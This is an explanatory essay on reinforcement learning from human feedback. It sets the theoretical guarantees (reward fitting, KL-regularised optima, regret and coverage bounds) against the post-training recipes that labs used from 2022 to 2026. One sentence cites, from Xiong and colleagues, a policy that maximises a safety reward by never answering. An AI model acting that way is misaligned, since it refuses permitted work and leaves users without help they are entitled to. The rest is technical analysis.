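# Algorithms in RLHF theory and algorithms in deployed language model training

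## How a language model is trained on feedback, and what a guarantee says

A large language model first learns to predict text. Its developer then trains it further on feedback about its answers, such as which of two replies a person prefers or whether a program passes its tests. Alignment theory, used here in the narrow sense of formal analysis of this second stage, includes proofs that certain algorithms learn good behaviour from a limited amount of feedback, but developers mostly use other algorithms. For example, the textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) omits policy gradient methods, the family behind most reinforcement learning on language models, although it calls them "the workhorse of deep reinforcement learning".

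### One prompt through the classic pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper in which OpenAI described InstructGPT, set the pattern for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One of its example prompts is "Write a story about a wise frog". Training starts with GPT-3, a model that has only learned to predict text. It gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and drawing one token after another produces a story. The probability of the whole story is the product of the token probabilities. A rule that gives a probability to every possible response to a prompt is called a policy, so the model is a policy.

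The first step is supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote answers of the kind OpenAI wanted, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them on roughly 13,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model then generated four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a contractor ranked each set. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

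Next comes the reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Fitting it to comparisons requires some link between numbers and choices, and the usual link is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are responses and $r$ is the reward. A frog story that scores one point higher than another wins 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher wins 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding five points to every story's score doesn't change the probabilities. If people on the whole prefer story A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of scores can reproduce their choices.

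In the last step, the policy writes responses to about 31,000 prompts without human labels, and the reward model scores the responses. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient algorithm, then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to the supervised model, which serves as the reference policy. Without the penalty, the policy could start producing text unlike anything the contractors compared, where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

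### The objective and its solution

Written out, the last step tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the policy $\pi$ writes the responses $y$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over those responses, of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of departure.

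This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point for training on comparisons without a separate reward model:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by an exponential of its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Substituting the formula into the objective shows why this policy is the maximum. For a single prompt, the objective for any policy $\pi$ equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive and is zero only if $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

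Suppose that only three frog stories exist.

| Story | Reward | Reference policy | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 28% | 0.2% |
| B | 1 | 30% | 38% | 5.2% |
| C | 2 | 10% | 34% | 94.6% |

At β = 1 the unscaled weights are 0.6 × 1, 0.3 × 2.72 and 0.1 × 7.39, which sum to 2.15. Dividing each weight by that sum gives the fourth column. Expected reward rises from 0.5 to 1.06, and subtracting the penalty of 0.30 leaves a net value of about 0.77. A policy that always wrote story C would get a reward of 2 but a penalty of 2.30, so it would do worse than the untrained reference.

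The best policy under this objective therefore spreads probability over several responses. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, observed that RLHF theory had typically aimed at a deterministic policy that always picks the top-scoring response. They analysed the KL-regularised problem instead because it is the one practitioners solve. As an example of what can go wrong without the regularisation, they describe a policy that maximises a safety reward by never answering.

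If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal mixture raises or lowers each response's probability under the reference by at most a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) bases its proofs on this bound.

$Z(x)$ is easy to compute with three stories. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens each, and $Z(x)$ is a sum over all of them. Developers can't compute the exact solution in practice, so they need an algorithm that approximates it.

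### One decision or many

Theorists describe the policy update as either a contextual bandit problem or a Markov decision process (MDP). In a contextual bandit, the policy receives a prompt, gives one whole response and gets a reward, which ends the episode. The response doesn't affect which prompt comes next. In an MDP, actions affect later states. At the token level, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the state. The policy gets the reward model's score at the last token.

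For a frog story, the two descriptions give the same objective, because the logarithm of a response's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. But they lead to different algorithms. The token-level view makes it natural to add a value function, another network that estimates at each point in the story how much reward is still to come, so that the update can credit some tokens more than others. PPO normally uses one. In his online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert contrasts PPO with simpler algorithms that assign every token the score of the whole response.

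Practitioners mix the bandit and token-by-token views. Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up a "bandit environment", yet they apply the KL penalty to each token and train a value function. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) reports a dispute over whether PPO suits RLHF. Critics argue that it suits RLHF poorly because one reward covers the whole response and the transitions are deterministic. The choice of view affects what a theorem covers. A proof about bandits does not cover errors in PPO's value function, because a bandit has no intermediate states to value. The bandit view also fits less well when a model runs code or searches the web between messages because, as Lambert notes, those are distinct decisions with their own consequences.

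### Tables, features and gradients

A second simplification is the tabular setting, in which each pair of prompt and response has its own parameter, so the learner cannot generalise from feedback on frog stories to toad stories. Foster and Rakhlin give a typical result for K prompts, A possible responses and T rounds of feedback, with rewards between 0 and 1. The total reward lost relative to the best policy is at most of the order of $\sqrt{AKT\log(eAKT)}$. Since no learner can lose more than T in T rounds, the bound is uninformative unless T exceeds AK, which no real training run could achieve with $10^{470}$ possible responses.

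In the linear setting, feedback on one response also helps estimate the rewards of others. A known, fixed function turns each prompt and response into a list of $d$ numbers, its features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The LinUCB algorithm then loses at most about $d\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, however many prompts and responses there are. Policies can also be linear, with the weighted sum determining a response's probability instead of its reward. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses such policies to model fine-tuning with features fixed by pretraining.

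*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, also computes its token scores as a weighted sum of features. Because the linear model keeps its features fixed instead of learning them as a transformer does, it resembles training only the last layer. RLHF usually changes the earlier layers as well.

LinUCB is a value-based algorithm. It estimates how good each option is and derives its behaviour from the estimates, here by taking the option with the highest estimate plus a bonus for uncertainty. Over whole responses, that means a search through the $10^{470}$. A policy gradient algorithm never searches. It samples a response, obtains a score $\Psi$ for it, and moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

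$$\Psi\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$$

which makes the response more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative.

In the three-story example, suppose each story has its own parameter, training starts from the reference policy, and there is no penalty. The average update to a story's parameter is then proportional to the story's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward of 0.5, which gives −0.30 for A, +0.15 for B and +0.15 for C. Story C exceeds the average by three times as much as B does, but the policy writes it a third as often, so their average updates are equal. A response that the policy almost never writes has almost no influence on training, however high its reward.

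### What a guarantee contains

A guarantee has four parts: an algorithm, a set of assumptions, a quantity that the theorem bounds, and a rate at which the bound changes with the amount of data or computation. The most common quantity is regret, the value the learner loses relative to the best policy, added up over rounds:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big]$$

Other theorems bound the number of samples or gradient steps the learner needs to come within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. A learner may need few comparisons but an infeasible amount of computation to use them, so Huang and colleagues ask for a bound on both samples and gradient steps.

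In each round of Wu and colleagues' algorithm, the current policy generates one response to a prompt, the reference policy generates another, and a person picks the better one. The learner refits its reward model to all comparisons so far, then sets the policy to the exact optimum for that reward model. The main assumption is that the true preferences lie in the class of functions the learner is fitting. If they do, regret on the KL-regularised objective over $T$ rounds grows like $\log T$. Earlier work on general preferences, which allow for cycles like the one among A, B and C, implied growth like $\sqrt{T}$. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, these are about 14 and 1,000. When the learner uses a fixed set of comparisons instead, the number it needs is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$.

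The strength of a guarantee depends on which quantity the theorem bounds. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) studies nearly the same procedure but measures only whether the fitted reward model ranks the best response first. By that measure, total regret stays below a fixed constant however long training runs, and the number of comparisons needed from a fixed set grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Reaching a tolerance of 0.001 instead of 0.01 takes only a fixed number of extra comparisons at this rate, but ten times as many at a rate of $1/\varepsilon$. The improvement requires the extra assumption that the best response always beats every alternative by some minimum margin. It also applies to a system that outputs the top-ranked response, while a deployed chatbot normally samples from its policy.

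### Realizability and response coverage

Nearly every theorem of this kind assumes realizability, which means that the fitted class contains the truth. *Bypassing the Monster* (2020) explains that in contextual bandits, if the true reward is in the class, the learner is competing with the best of all policies, so small regret means high reward. Without realizability, a learner can match the best policy in its class and still do badly, because every policy in the class may be poor.

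There is reason to doubt that realizability holds in RLHF. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives the example of a reward model much smaller than the policy. InstructGPT fits this description, since OpenAI used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for a 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computation and partly because training larger ones could be unstable. These reward models predicted about 72% of choices by the contractors who had supplied their training data and about 70% of choices by others. That is close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with each other, but it is only weak evidence for realizability, because it averages over responses written by the policies of the time, and realizability concerns all responses.

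A different kind of condition concerns the starting model. Response coverage, as Huang and colleagues define it, is the expected number of samples a policy needs to produce an optimal response, averaged over prompts:

$$C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\text{optimal responses} \mid x)}\right]$$

Lower coverage is better. If story C is the only optimal response to the frog prompt, the reference policy has a coverage of 10 on that prompt, and the optimum at β = 1 has a coverage of about 3.

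The averaging gives hard prompts a lot of weight. Suppose a model faces two prompts equally often and writes an optimal response half the time on one and once in a hundred attempts on the other. Its coverage is (2 + 100)/2 = 51, although it succeeds on about a quarter of its attempts overall. A single prompt that the model can never answer optimally makes the coverage infinite.

The simplest way to get better responses from a model is to draw N responses and keep the best, and how well this works depends on coverage. The chance that none of the N responses is optimal is at most $C_\pi/N$. For the two prompts above, this bound guarantees a failure rate of at most 10% with 510 samples. The actual rate is about 0.3%, so even a correct and useful bound can be about thirty times too high. Chen and colleagues use a related measure, the coverage profile, which is the probability that a response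 drawn from a target distribution is at least N times less likely under the model than under the target. They prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for this kind of selection to succeed, and show in a graph reasoning task that the usual pretraining loss can improve while selection gets worse.

### When a guarantee transfers

A guarantee applies to a deployed model if the deployed algorithm matches the analysed one, the assumptions hold, and the bound is small enough at the sizes used in practice to rule out some possible outcomes.

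Comparing the theorem of Wu and colleagues with InstructGPT shows how demanding this requirement is. Their algorithm moves to the exact optimum after every comparison. OpenAI took gradient steps towards an optimum that it could not compute, and gathered most of its comparisons from the supervised models before PPO began. Proofs about policy gradients are hard to apply for a similar reason, because they assume that the policy being updated wrote the responses. Developers generate text and update the model in parallel to save time, so the text comes from a slightly older policy. Lambert therefore describes recent empirical results as "slightly outside of the theoretical proofs". Whether a mismatch this small matters depends on the proof.

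The theorem's regret bound is proportional to $e^{1/\beta}$, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This factor is about 7 at β = 0.5 and 485 million at β = 0.05, and the bound also multiplies it by a measure of how rich the fitted class is. By comparison, 33,000 prompts with at most 36 comparisons each yield no more than 1.2 million comparisons. Because regret can grow only by a small amount per round, a bound in the hundreds of millions rules out nothing over 1.2 million comparisons. Raising β lowers the bound but also limits how much training can change the policy. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy can make no response more than about seven times as likely as it was before training.

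## The training recipes labs have used, 2022 to 2026

InstructGPT's training used one round of supervised fine-tuning, one reward model and one run of PPO. By 2026, a leading open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) could combine the results of ten or more reinforcement learning runs, and its last training stage was often not reinforcement learning.

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces this change through developers' technical reports. Lambert and Timbers had both built such recipes at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. They think post-training, the part of training that follows text prediction, changed more in the year to June 2026 than in the three years before. From 2023 on, the survey mostly covers open-weight models, because closed labs publish too little about their training.

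### More rounds, simpler updates

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. Its training used the same components as InstructGPT's but repeated them over several rounds, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Each round began with rejection sampling, in which the model generates several responses to a prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the model is trained to imitate it. Meta applied PPO after rejection sampling.

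A year later, Meta trained Llama 3 without PPO. In each of six rounds, it fitted a reward model, sampled several responses to every prompt, used the best ones for supervised tuning, and then applied direct preference optimization (DPO) to pairs of responses. The best models from each round seeded the next. Llama 3 therefore had no online reinforcement learning, in which the policy is updated directly from the scores of its fresh responses. Meta used the reward model only to filter responses, so a winning response had the same effect whether it won by 0.1 points or by three, unlike in a policy gradient update.

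Repeating the process also loosens the tie between a model and its reference policy. DPO needs a reference policy, normally the model at the start of the DPO stage, so in a recipe with many rounds the reference moves along with the model. Suppose that every round reached the exact optimum for one unchanging reward, with the previous round's model as its reference. The exponential factors would multiply, and $n$ rounds at β would lead to the same policy as a single round at β/n:

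$$\pi_n(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\, e^{n\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Four rounds at β = 1 would give frog story C the same 94.6% as one round at β = 0.25. At β = 0.5, a response could become at most about seven times as likely after one round, and about 160,000 times as likely after six. Real rounds don't match these calculations, because developers refit the reward model and stop short of the optimum. Still, a theorem that assumes one fixed reference policy applies to at most one round.

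Ai2's Tülu 3, from November 2024, used supervised tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward comes from a check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known one. The Tülu 3 paper gave this kind of training its name. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert recalls that Ai2 wanted to beat Llama 3's post-training results but could not scale its organisation as far, which he says was a big reason for the simpler workflow. Ai2 applied the same recipe to its Olmo 2 model a month later.

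### Reinforcement learning becomes the main stage

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1. Its engineers first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model with no supervised stage. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that replaces the value network by scoring each response against others to the same prompt.

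R1-Zero supplied reasoning examples for R1. DeepSeek trained R1 with a short supervised stage, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, more supervised tuning on filtered samples, and a final reinforcement learning run. Most of the improvement came from verifiable rewards. DeepSeek then used R1 to train smaller models. Timbers notes that supervised tuning, which had previously served to make a model generally useful, mainly prepared R1 for reinforcement learning.

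DPO began to disappear from the leading recipes at about the same time, as Timbers observes in the Interconnects conversation. Developers kept using preferences, but as part of the reward in the reinforcement learning stage. None of the six recipes from 2026 in the survey lists a DPO stage. However, Xiaomi trained the specialists behind one of the six models, MiMo-V2-Flash, with what Lambert and Timbers call "older style" recipes, which might include DPO.

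Ai2 kept DPO in Olmo 3, released in late 2025. The reasoning and instruction-following versions both go through supervised tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as Tülu 3 did. Lambert describes Olmo 3 as adding reasoning to an existing recipe, which was easier than rebuilding R1's recipe but, in his opinion, has a lower performance ceiling. He also doubts that a recipe centred on reinforcement learning would have helped models of Olmo's size, roughly 7 to 30 billion parameters. Labs' move away from DPO in the largest models is therefore weak evidence that smaller ones should drop it.

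Developers also still train on preference pairs to fix specific faults in a model. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, released with their training data, logs and code. Long tasks had made the models with 3.7 and 7 billion parameters prone to repeating themselves in loops. Their developers added a short final stage, Final Token Preference Optimization, which trains on preference pairs taken from the models' own looping outputs.

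### Specialists and a single student

The next change came in steps across DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek-V3, in December 2024, had supervised tuning followed by GRPO. For DeepSeek-V3.2, a year later, the company trained six specialists by reinforcement learning, used them to produce supervised tuning data for one model, and then trained that model on a mixture of tasks in a single GRPO run. For DeepSeek-V4, in April 2026, it replaced the mixed run with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes text and training moves its probabilities for the possible tokens at each position towards those of a teacher model.

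*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate expert model for each domain, including mathematics, coding, instruction following and agentic work, where a model uses tools over many steps. Each expert gets supervised tuning on its domain and then GRPO. DeepSeek also trains separate experts for different levels of reasoning effort, with different length penalties. Rules and test cases supply the reward where an answer is easy to check, and the model itself acts as the judge on other tasks. More than ten experts then serve as teachers for one student, each on its own kind of task. Keeping all these large teachers in memory at once would be impractical, so DeepSeek stores their parameters centrally and loads them when needed.

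Xiaomi had published a recipe of this type for MiMo-V2-Flash in January 2026, with about six teachers. Lambert and Timbers credit it as the first clear example of multi-teacher on-policy distillation. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, in June, Nvidia used more than ten teachers and distilled twice, refreshing the teachers in between.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, took up the method the following month. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding domains at several levels of reasoning effort. According to two commentaries on the full report, *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* and *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot used nine teachers, one for each combination of three domains and three effort levels. Moonshot controlled effort by setting a token budget for each problem and giving a reward of −1 when the model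 exceeded it. It began training with the largest budget and gradually lowered it to obtain the models that reason more briefly.

Lambert and Timbers give three reasons why labs turned to specialist models. First, a single run on mathematics, code and agentic tasks eventually improves one ability at the expense of another. Second, separate teams can train specialists in parallel. Third, researchers had learned how to make on-policy distillation work.

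Other developers describe the same conflict between domains. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) recounts an attempt to train one model on several domains by tuning the balance among them. The developers struggled to get good results in all of them, so they trained specialist models and distilled them into one student, with equal shares of each domain in every batch. DeepSeek's engineers likewise write that distillation avoids the performance loss common when developers merge parameters or mix domains in one run.

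Moonshot's most recent model is evidence that domains need not conflict. In October 2026, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on its Kimi product site as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including "large-scale joint RL" across hundreds of domains. Moonshot reports gains in every domain and attributes them to work on the whole training system, including the scheduling of text generation and quality checks on the training environments. The conflict that other developers met may therefore come partly from engineering. The evidence is weaker, though, because the announcement is a launch post and not a technical report, as Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Kimi K3 had also already absorbed nine specialists, so the joint run may have built on that merger instead of replacing it.

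When Amazon (2026) introduced its own open-weight model, Ergo, on December 1, it reported that K3.1 Pro scored highest in its comparison on the software engineering benchmark DeepSWE, with 77.9% to Ergo's 74.2%.

### Recipes that don't fit the pattern

Some developers merge their specialist models by supervised tuning instead of on-policy distillation. For MAI-Thinking-1, from June 2026, Microsoft first did three specialist reinforcement learning runs. It then tuned a single model on text the specialists had written, and trained that model further with a final reinforcement learning run. DeepSeek had earlier trained DeepSeek-V3.2 in much the same way.

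For its largest model, with 375 billion parameters, the K2-Horizon team trained five experts and then merged their parameters directly. The experts covered search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while abstaining when appropriate. The merge took a few minutes and retained most of each expert's gains. This seems to conflict with DeepSeek's remark about merging, although the merged model did have gaps, for example with unfamiliar formats for agentic tasks, which the team closed with supervised tuning. The tuning took 8.6 of the 13.3 days of post-training, compared with 4.7 for reinforcement learning, where the experts trained in parallel.

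The smallest K2-Horizon model, with 0.9 billion parameters, needed a different training order than the larger ones. When the team applied its mathematics recipe, the policy's entropy collapsed, meaning that it concentrated its probability on a few responses and stopped trying varied ones. The team switched to alternating runs on mathematics and code, trained two further experts from the resulting model, merged them, and finished with on-policy distillation instead of supervised tuning.

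According to the survey, two other recipes from early 2026 did not train specialists in parallel. The Chinese developer Zhipu trained GLM-5 in successive stages of reinforcement learning, first on reasoning, then on agentic tasks and then on general ones, with distillation across the stages. Moonshot used a joint reinforcement learning stage in *Kimi K2* (2025), and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes joint reinforcement learning on text and images after supervised tuning on text alone. In conversation, however, Timbers counts both Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 among the models with a specialist stage. Lambert replies that the classification can depend on whether people treat specialist training or distillation as the milestone.

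### The recipes side by side

The table gives the main post-training stages in order, leaving out preparatory supervised tuning where it adds nothing.

| Model | Date | Source of reward | Update algorithm | Who writes the training text | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Mar 2022 | Reward model fitted to human rankings | PPO | Contractors, then the policy | Supervised model |
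| Llama 2 | Jul 2023 | Two reward models | Rejection sampling, then PPO, in rounds | The policy (inferred) | – |
| Llama 3 | Jul 2024 | Reward model as a filter; preference pairs | Rejection sampling, supervised tuning, DPO, in six rounds | Best models of earlier rounds (inferred) | Model entering DPO (inferred) |
| Tülu 3 | Nov 2024 | Preference pairs, then checks | DPO, then RL | The policy, in the RL stage (inferred) | Model entering DPO (inferred) |
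| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | Mainly checks | GRPO, with supervised tuning between runs | The policy; filtered samples for tuning | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 2025 | Checks and reward models (inferred from V4) | RL on six specialists, supervised tuning, mixed GRPO | Specialists, then the policy | – |
| Olmo 3 | Dec 2025 | Preference pairs, then checks | DPO, then RL | The policy, in the RL stage (inferred) | Model entering DPO (inferred) |
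| MiMo-V2-Flash | Jan 2026 | About six teachers | On-policy distillation | The student | Teachers in its place (inferred) |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | – | Joint RL on text and images | The policy (inferred) | – |
| GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | – | RL in three stages, with distillation | The policy (inferred) | – |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Apr 2026 | Checks and a model as judge, then teachers | GRPO on specialists, on-policy distillation | Each specialist, then the student | Unidentified in RL; teachers in its place later (inferred) |
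| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Jun 2026 | More than ten teachers | On-policy distillation, twice | The student | Teachers in its place (inferred) |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Jun 2026 | – | RL on three specialists, supervised tuning, RL | Specialists, then the policy | – |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | Task rewards, then nine teachers | RL on nine models, on-policy distillation | Each specialist, then the student | Teachers in its place (inferred) |
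| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Oct 2026 | – | Joint RL | The policy (inferred) | – |
| K2-Horizon 375B | Nov 2026 | Verifiers | RL on five experts, parameter merging, supervised tuning | Each expert, then demonstrations | – |

The rows for InstructGPT, DeepSeek-V4 and K2-Horizon come from the developers' own reports. The Kimi K3 row combines the report's abstract with the two commentaries, and the K3.1 Pro row comes from the launch post alone. The other rows come mainly from the survey, which summarises and links to the developers' reports. The survey grew out of slides made with AI assistance, so small details such as the number of teachers are less certain than the order of the stages. "Inferred" marks an entry that follows from how the algorithm works or from a related model, and a dash marks one that can't be determined from these sources. Ergo and Zhipu's later GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 have no row because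 their recipes are unconfirmed.

The reference policy column has the most gaps. Lambert and Timbers don't list reference policies, and DeepSeek mentions reference models only in passing, in a discussion of low-precision arithmetic. Yet to apply most theorems about the KL-regularised objective, one needs to know which policy the penalty refers to. In the distillation stages, the student is penalised for departing from its teachers, so the teachers serve as the reference policies, as the supervised model did in InstructGPT. Different prompts then have different reference policies.

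Even when a policy is trained on text it generated, that text may come from several versions of the policy. When training Kimi K3, Moonshot paused generation once a set fraction of the responses was complete and continued the unfinished ones after the next update, so a long response could begin under one version and end under a later one.

DeepSeek records every token as the model produces it, so that when a hardware failure or a more urgent job interrupts text generation, the response can resume where it stopped. Restarting interrupted responses from the beginning would favour short ones, because they are more likely to finish. If an interruption came once every 10,000 tokens on average, about 90% of 1,000-token responses would finish without interruption, but only 14% of 20,000-token responses would. The training text would then no longer be the fair sample from the policy that policy gradient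 proofs require.

The last stage in each row matters for any guarantee about the released model. A proof about GRPO could apply to one of DeepSeek-V4's specialists, which has a narrower task and a more uniform reward than a mixed run would. But users talk to the student model distilled from those specialists. Extending the proof to the student would require a second result that bounds how much performance is lost in distillation on the prompts users send.

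*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a student model distilled from two experts, one trained for reasoning and agentic tasks and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The type of task determines which expert supervises each response, so the choice of prompts matters for safety. The effect of the safety training on the student's agentic behaviour depends on how often the second expert supervises agentic tasks, and on how well what the student learns from it in conversation carries over to them.

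## Reward models: linear rewards in theory, judges and verifiers in practice

The specialists and teachers in these recipes all learned from a reward, so a proof about the policy update is only as useful as that reward. Theorists have mostly studied linear rewards fitted to comparisons, while developers have moved from neural reward models towards automatic checks and, in DeepSeek-V4, a language model as a judge.

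### Fitting a linear reward to comparisons

The central result about learning from a fixed set of comparisons comes from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that the true reward has the form

$$r(x,y) = \theta^* \cdot \phi(x,y)$$

with $d$ features $\phi$ and unknown weights $\theta^*$. For a language model, they take $\phi$ to be the output of the pretrained network without its last layer. People choose between responses as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The learner fits the weights by maximum likelihood, making the recorded choices as probable as possible, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT's reward model.

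Let $z_i$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison $i$. With $n$ comparisons, the fitted weights $\hat\theta$ satisfy, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((\hat\theta-\theta^*)\cdot z_i\big)^2} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\, n}}$$

The left-hand side is the typical error in the predicted reward gap, averaged over the pairs that people compared. The proof does not specify the constant $C$. The value of $\gamma$ is small when a single comparison can provide only a little information. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound.

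A reward model's error can be small on the compared pairs but large on other responses. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with one prompt, four responses and true reward weights of −1, 0.1 and 0.9. In this example, such an error leads to a bad policy.

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 with Q |
| Q | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | n − 1 with P, one with R |
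| R | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | one with Q |
| S | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

P and Q differ only in the second feature, so thousands of comparisons between them give an accurate estimate of the second weight but no information about the first. The only evidence about the first weight comes from a single comparison between Q and R. Q is one point worse than R but still wins 27% of the time, and when it does, the fitted first weight is positive. A policy that maximizes the fitted reward will then write P or Q, which are at least a point worse than S. More comparisons of P with Q don't help, and the average loss stays above 0.1 however large $n$ becomes.

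### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

The solution is to be pessimistic about the fitted reward where there is little data. The learner considers every weight vector within the fit's error bound and scores each policy by the lowest expected reward any of them gives it. This amounts to subtracting a penalty from the fitted reward. For P and Q the penalty stays large, because their rewards depend on the first weight. S lacks the first feature, so its penalty shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the learner eventually picks S even though nobody compared it with anything. Zhu and colleagues simulated this case with 10 to 500 comparisons. More comparisons made the fit more accurate on the compared pairs, but only the pessimistic policy improved.

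In general, the pessimistic policy loses at most the error bound above times a coverage factor. This factor is small if the compared responses differ in the features that the best responses have. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the dependence on $d$ and $n$ by more than a constant factor.

If the reward model is a neural network, a developer would have to search for the most pessimistic one among those that fit the comparisons about equally well. Zhu and colleagues concede that their algorithm may not be directly implementable in that case. They suggest that the KL penalty in InstructGPT's training has a similar effect, since it keeps the policy close to text that the data cover.

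### What a million comparisons would guarantee

Take 4,096 features, a million comparisons and rewards between −5 and 5, so that no policy can lose more than 10. Set $C$ and the coverage factor to 1. Then $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 0.064, and the bound on the loss is $0.064/\gamma$, where

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2+e^{g}+e^{-g}}$$

and $g$ is the largest possible gap between two rewards, here 10. This expression is the variance of a single choice between responses that far apart. At a gap of 10, the better response wins 99.995% of the time, so the choice reveals almost nothing about whether the gap is 8 or 10. The value of $1/\gamma$ is about 22,000, and the bound is about 1,410.

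A bound of 1,410 is useless to a developer because the loss can't exceed 10. Lowering the bound to 1 would take about two trillion comparisons. The lemma as printed uses a gap of 5, which would give a bound of 9.6, but its proof uses 10. The coverage factor of 1 is also optimistic. It could be about 45 if the compared pairs differed equally in all 4,096 directions.

The actual error is probably much smaller, because the proof treats every comparison as if it had the largest possible gap. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. If all gaps were equal, Bradley–Terry choices would produce that rate at a gap of about 1.65, where the variance of a choice is 0.135. Using 0.135 for $\gamma$ would give a bound of about 0.5, which would be useful on a scale of 10. The proof doesn't allow this substitution, but the calculation suggests that the worst-case constant is what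 makes the bound so large, and that a million comparisons could be enough to fit a reward that is actually linear.

### A bound that counts prompts

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, assume that the developer already has the true reward, so their theorem involves no reward fitting and no comparisons. They ask how well a policy trained on $n$ prompts does on new ones. The reward is again linear in fixed features, and the policy has the exponential form of the KL-regularised optimum.

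Their main assumption is a feature coverage condition. Responses to the training prompts vary along certain directions in feature space. The condition requires these directions to capture nearly all of the feature vector of every possible prompt-response pair, with a remainder no longer than about $1/n$. If the condition holds, the loss on the KL-regularised objective falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of features.

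The $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate holds for a policy at which the gradient of the training objective is zero. Running gradient ascent for $T$ steps adds an error of order $T^{-1/4}$, or $T^{-1/8}$ if each step uses one random prompt. Matching the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate therefore takes on the order of $n^2$ steps, or $n^4$ with single-prompt updates. For InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts, that is nearly a billion steps, or about $10^{18}$ with single-prompt updates.

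The constants make this bound loose too. With rewards between −5 and 5, β = 1, 95% confidence and the most favourable features the formula allows, the printed bound for 31,000 prompts is about 73, while a reference policy with no training loses at most 10. The bound falls below 10 only at roughly 3.5 million prompts.
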